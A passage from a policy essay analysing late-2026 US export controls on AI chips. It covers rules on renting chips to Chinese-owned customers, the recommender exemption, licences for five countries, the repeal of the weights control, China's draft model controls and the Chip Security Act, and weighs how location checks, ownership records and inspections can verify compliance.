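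Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, which is unsurprising given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

### A permitted place and a prohibited customer

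Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s and leases 1,000 of them to a company registered in Singapore. The lease totals 15,800,000 TPP, well above the threshold. The operator can show that its chips are where they should be. The chips sign fresh nonces and respond to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, and an unannounced inspection finds every serial number in its rack.

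Under § 744.24, the operator needs a licence if the Singapore company's parent is in Shenzhen, but not if the parent is in Osaka. The signatures, timed replies and serial numbers are identical in both cases, so BIS cannot use them to tell where the parent is.

Evidence about ownership comes from company registers, accounts, shareholder lists and bank payments. The rule requires data centres to check their customers carefully, including for indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. This is easy for a well-known listed company, but much harder for a private company whose registered shareholder is another private company in a country that publishes little of this information. Even C4ADS, which investigates such networks professionally, could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

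Most cloud customers rent far too little compute to matter here, which makes it more manageable to identify those who do. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s costs almost $17 million a year. An operator can afford to find out who the customer is before signing a contract of that size, and usually wants to know whether the customer can pay.

An operator can establish who owns a customer without knowing who uses the chips. A Japanese-owned company could resell its access to somebody in Shenzhen, and the rule covers indirect access too. The operator may see where logins come from, but a network address identifies only the last computer in the chain. The reseller knows its own customers, so the operator has to rely on the reseller's checks. US regulators had already tried to deal with this problem in January, when they published a rule on sales of advanced chips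 to China that obliges the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

The amount of computing power a customer uses is the easiest fact to establish, because the operator meters it for billing. To hide a large Chinese customer, an operator would have to falsify its bills as well as its reports, or explain where the extra money came from.

### The exemption for recommender systems

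The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos an app plays next. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption covers computing used only for this purpose, and companies must meet reporting requirements. ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for TikTok's video feed, but not to train a chatbot.

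This exemption depends on what the chips are calculating, which location tests and ownership records can't show. Recommender systems and chatbots both run on large neural networks, and the same GPU can switch between them in minutes. The operator can read the contract and the customer's reports, and can monitor chip utilization and data traffic. Utilization for a feed that serves millions of people should rise and fall with their daily habits, while a training run tends to keep the chips busy day and night. But recommender systems need training too, so these patterns can suggest what the chips are being used for but can't prove it.

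Confidential computing makes this check harder because it would hide a customer's misuse of the exemption from the operator. Attestation could help if the customer agreed to load only a program that the operator had inspected and that was too narrow to load a language model.

### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule does depend on where chips go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They don't need one if the chips are for a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary, as long as they meet the reporting requirements. Stan says these reports are monthly.

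This exclusion applies only to the five-country licences. If an American neocloud in Johor rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the data centre rule would still apply.

Pings and inspections are most useful for this part, because the main uncertainty is whether a chip sent to Malaysia is still there. Both methods need a list of expected locations, which the licences supply because applicants tell BIS who is buying the chips, how many, and for what site. For American companies, the list has to come from the reports, which are made by companies involved in the sale.

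An American headquarters is easy to verify but only a rough guide to risk. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro, a California company, helped divert servers to China.

The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that far more chips have been diverted than public records show. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be around a million chips if an H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. C4ADS's shipping records accounted for roughly 450. The larger figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of where AI chips are made and where they go, and a small error about a few large buyers could change it considerably. Even a tenth of that number would justify the concern about these countries.

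Governments in the region have evidence that the US lacks. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance US AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. Its trade ministry told reporters it was checking whether chips imported by the company Speedmatrix had been lawfully re-exported. Customs records don't come from the buyer, but they omit smugglers who never applied for a permit. Singapore's ministries said they were reviewing the US rule and discussing its scope with Washington.

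The commercial effects came quickly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that Nvidia told partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Some of this business may return once licences are granted. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

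### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier and more ambitious scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last week in office. The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits. The bottom tier contained Macau and the embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Every other country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could double by reaching an agreement with the US government. Small orders, of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient (about 1,700 H100s), did not need an individual licence.

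To enforce the quotas, BIS would have had to know how many chips each country already had and whether those chips had stayed there. The November rule has no quotas, so BIS can concentrate on particular buyers and customers.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced the first US export control on model weights. It added a new class of controlled goods, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting these weights would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries.

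The rule would have affected cloud companies as well as developers. A Chinese company's American subsidiary might rent chips in Texas, train a model on them and send the weights to China. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes guidance that warned US cloud providers to look out for cases like this, in which they train an advanced model for a foreign company's subsidiary and then hand over the weights. The provider can investigate the subsidiary's owner before handing over the weights, but it cannot track them afterwards.

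BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the removal of 4E091 in November 2026 ended a control that had never operated. The removal mainly settles the law, since a developer sending a closed model to a foreign data centre no longer has to ask whether 4E091 applies. Other restrictions, such as those on dealing with blacklisted companies, can still cover the transfer, but no class of US export controls now applies specifically to model weights.

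Export rules therefore control the rental of chips more tightly than the handling of model weights. A data centre in Johor needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, while the protection of model weights that may have cost a billion dollars to produce depends largely on the developer's own policy and contracts.

A practical argument for treating chips and model weights differently is that chips are heavy, countable and made by a few companies, while no inspector could have ruled out an extra copy of the weights in the wrong country. But a law on weights could have been useful without that kind of proof. It would have allowed prosecutors to punish illegal transfers that came to light, and given developers a reason to record who received the weights.

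### China's proposal on models

China's commerce ministry, by contrast, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving people abroad access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

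Under this draft, the need for a licence depends on where the model is, regardless of where its users are. A Chinese developer could serve customers in São Paulo from servers in Shanghai without a licence, but would need one to put the same restricted model on servers in São Paulo. The American data centre rule is almost the opposite, since it applies to a Chinese user wherever the chips are.

A Chinese regulator would have trouble checking this from the outside, because proof that the model runs in Shanghai doesn't rule out a second copy in Brazil. A contract with a Brazilian data centre, a bill for GPUs there, or unusually fast answers would be better evidence. Shanghai is about 18,500 km from São Paulo, so a signal's round trip takes at least 123 milliseconds. If answers to new questions regularly began to reach São Paulo sooner than that, they would have to come from somewhere closer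 than Shanghai.

Because the developer is in China, the ministry can demand its records and question its engineers, an advantage BIS lacks with foreign data centres. Published models are exempt, so the ministry also does not have to try to track files that anyone can download.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a mechanism, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, such as timed pings or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and one would be enough.

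The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in an earlier version. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. The first requirement is therefore unlikely to involve newly designed chips.

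Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for each visit. The objection is sound, and the alleged relabelling of replicas in the Supermicro case illustrates it. The department could still make its audits unannounced, since the quoted definition doesn't forbid that.

#### Its chances in the defence bill

Supporters want to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved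 another. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text, which Rehman expected in December.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled on 3 December that he supported a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as the first time he had done so. It does not name the bills, so his support for the Chip Security Act is likely but not certain. The act had not become law by 5 December.

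Its supporters include co-sponsor Bill Foster and the CAIS Action Fund, while the semiconductor industry's main trade group opposes it. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

### Whether to require technical checks by law

The best argument for a legal requirement is that Nvidia can drop its own requirement. It can choose which customers must run its monitoring software and change its mind when sales are weak. A law could cover every exported AI chip. It would also impose the same costs on competing American chip makers, so none would lose business to another by being stricter.

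A requirement would be most valuable for the five-country licences, which give an agency already short of inspectors many more shipments to follow.

The opponents' best argument is that a law might fix a method in place before anyone has tried it on hundreds of thousands of chips, and that foreign buyers who dislike the method can turn to Huawei. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions on China but warns that badly designed ones damage American interests. The bill's loose wording partly answers the opponents' objection, because the Commerce Department could begin with inspections and add pings later. However, the wording would also let the department choose a weak method and do nothing more.

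A second argument against the bill is that smuggling is a shrinking part of the problem. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them into Shanghai, and a location check would not reveal the rental. This objection was stronger before November. If the data centre rule now makes renting harder, smuggling will become more attractive again, and it will be more useful to know where the chips are.

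Congress may also pass a law that covers chip rentals directly. According to Patel and colleagues, the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would give BIS explicit power to control remote access. BIS currently regulates rentals through the export or transfer of the chips involved. A clearer legal basis would make cases easier to bring, but investigators would still have to prove who was behind the customer. To prove this, BIS probably needs accountants and people who can read foreign company registers more than new firmware.
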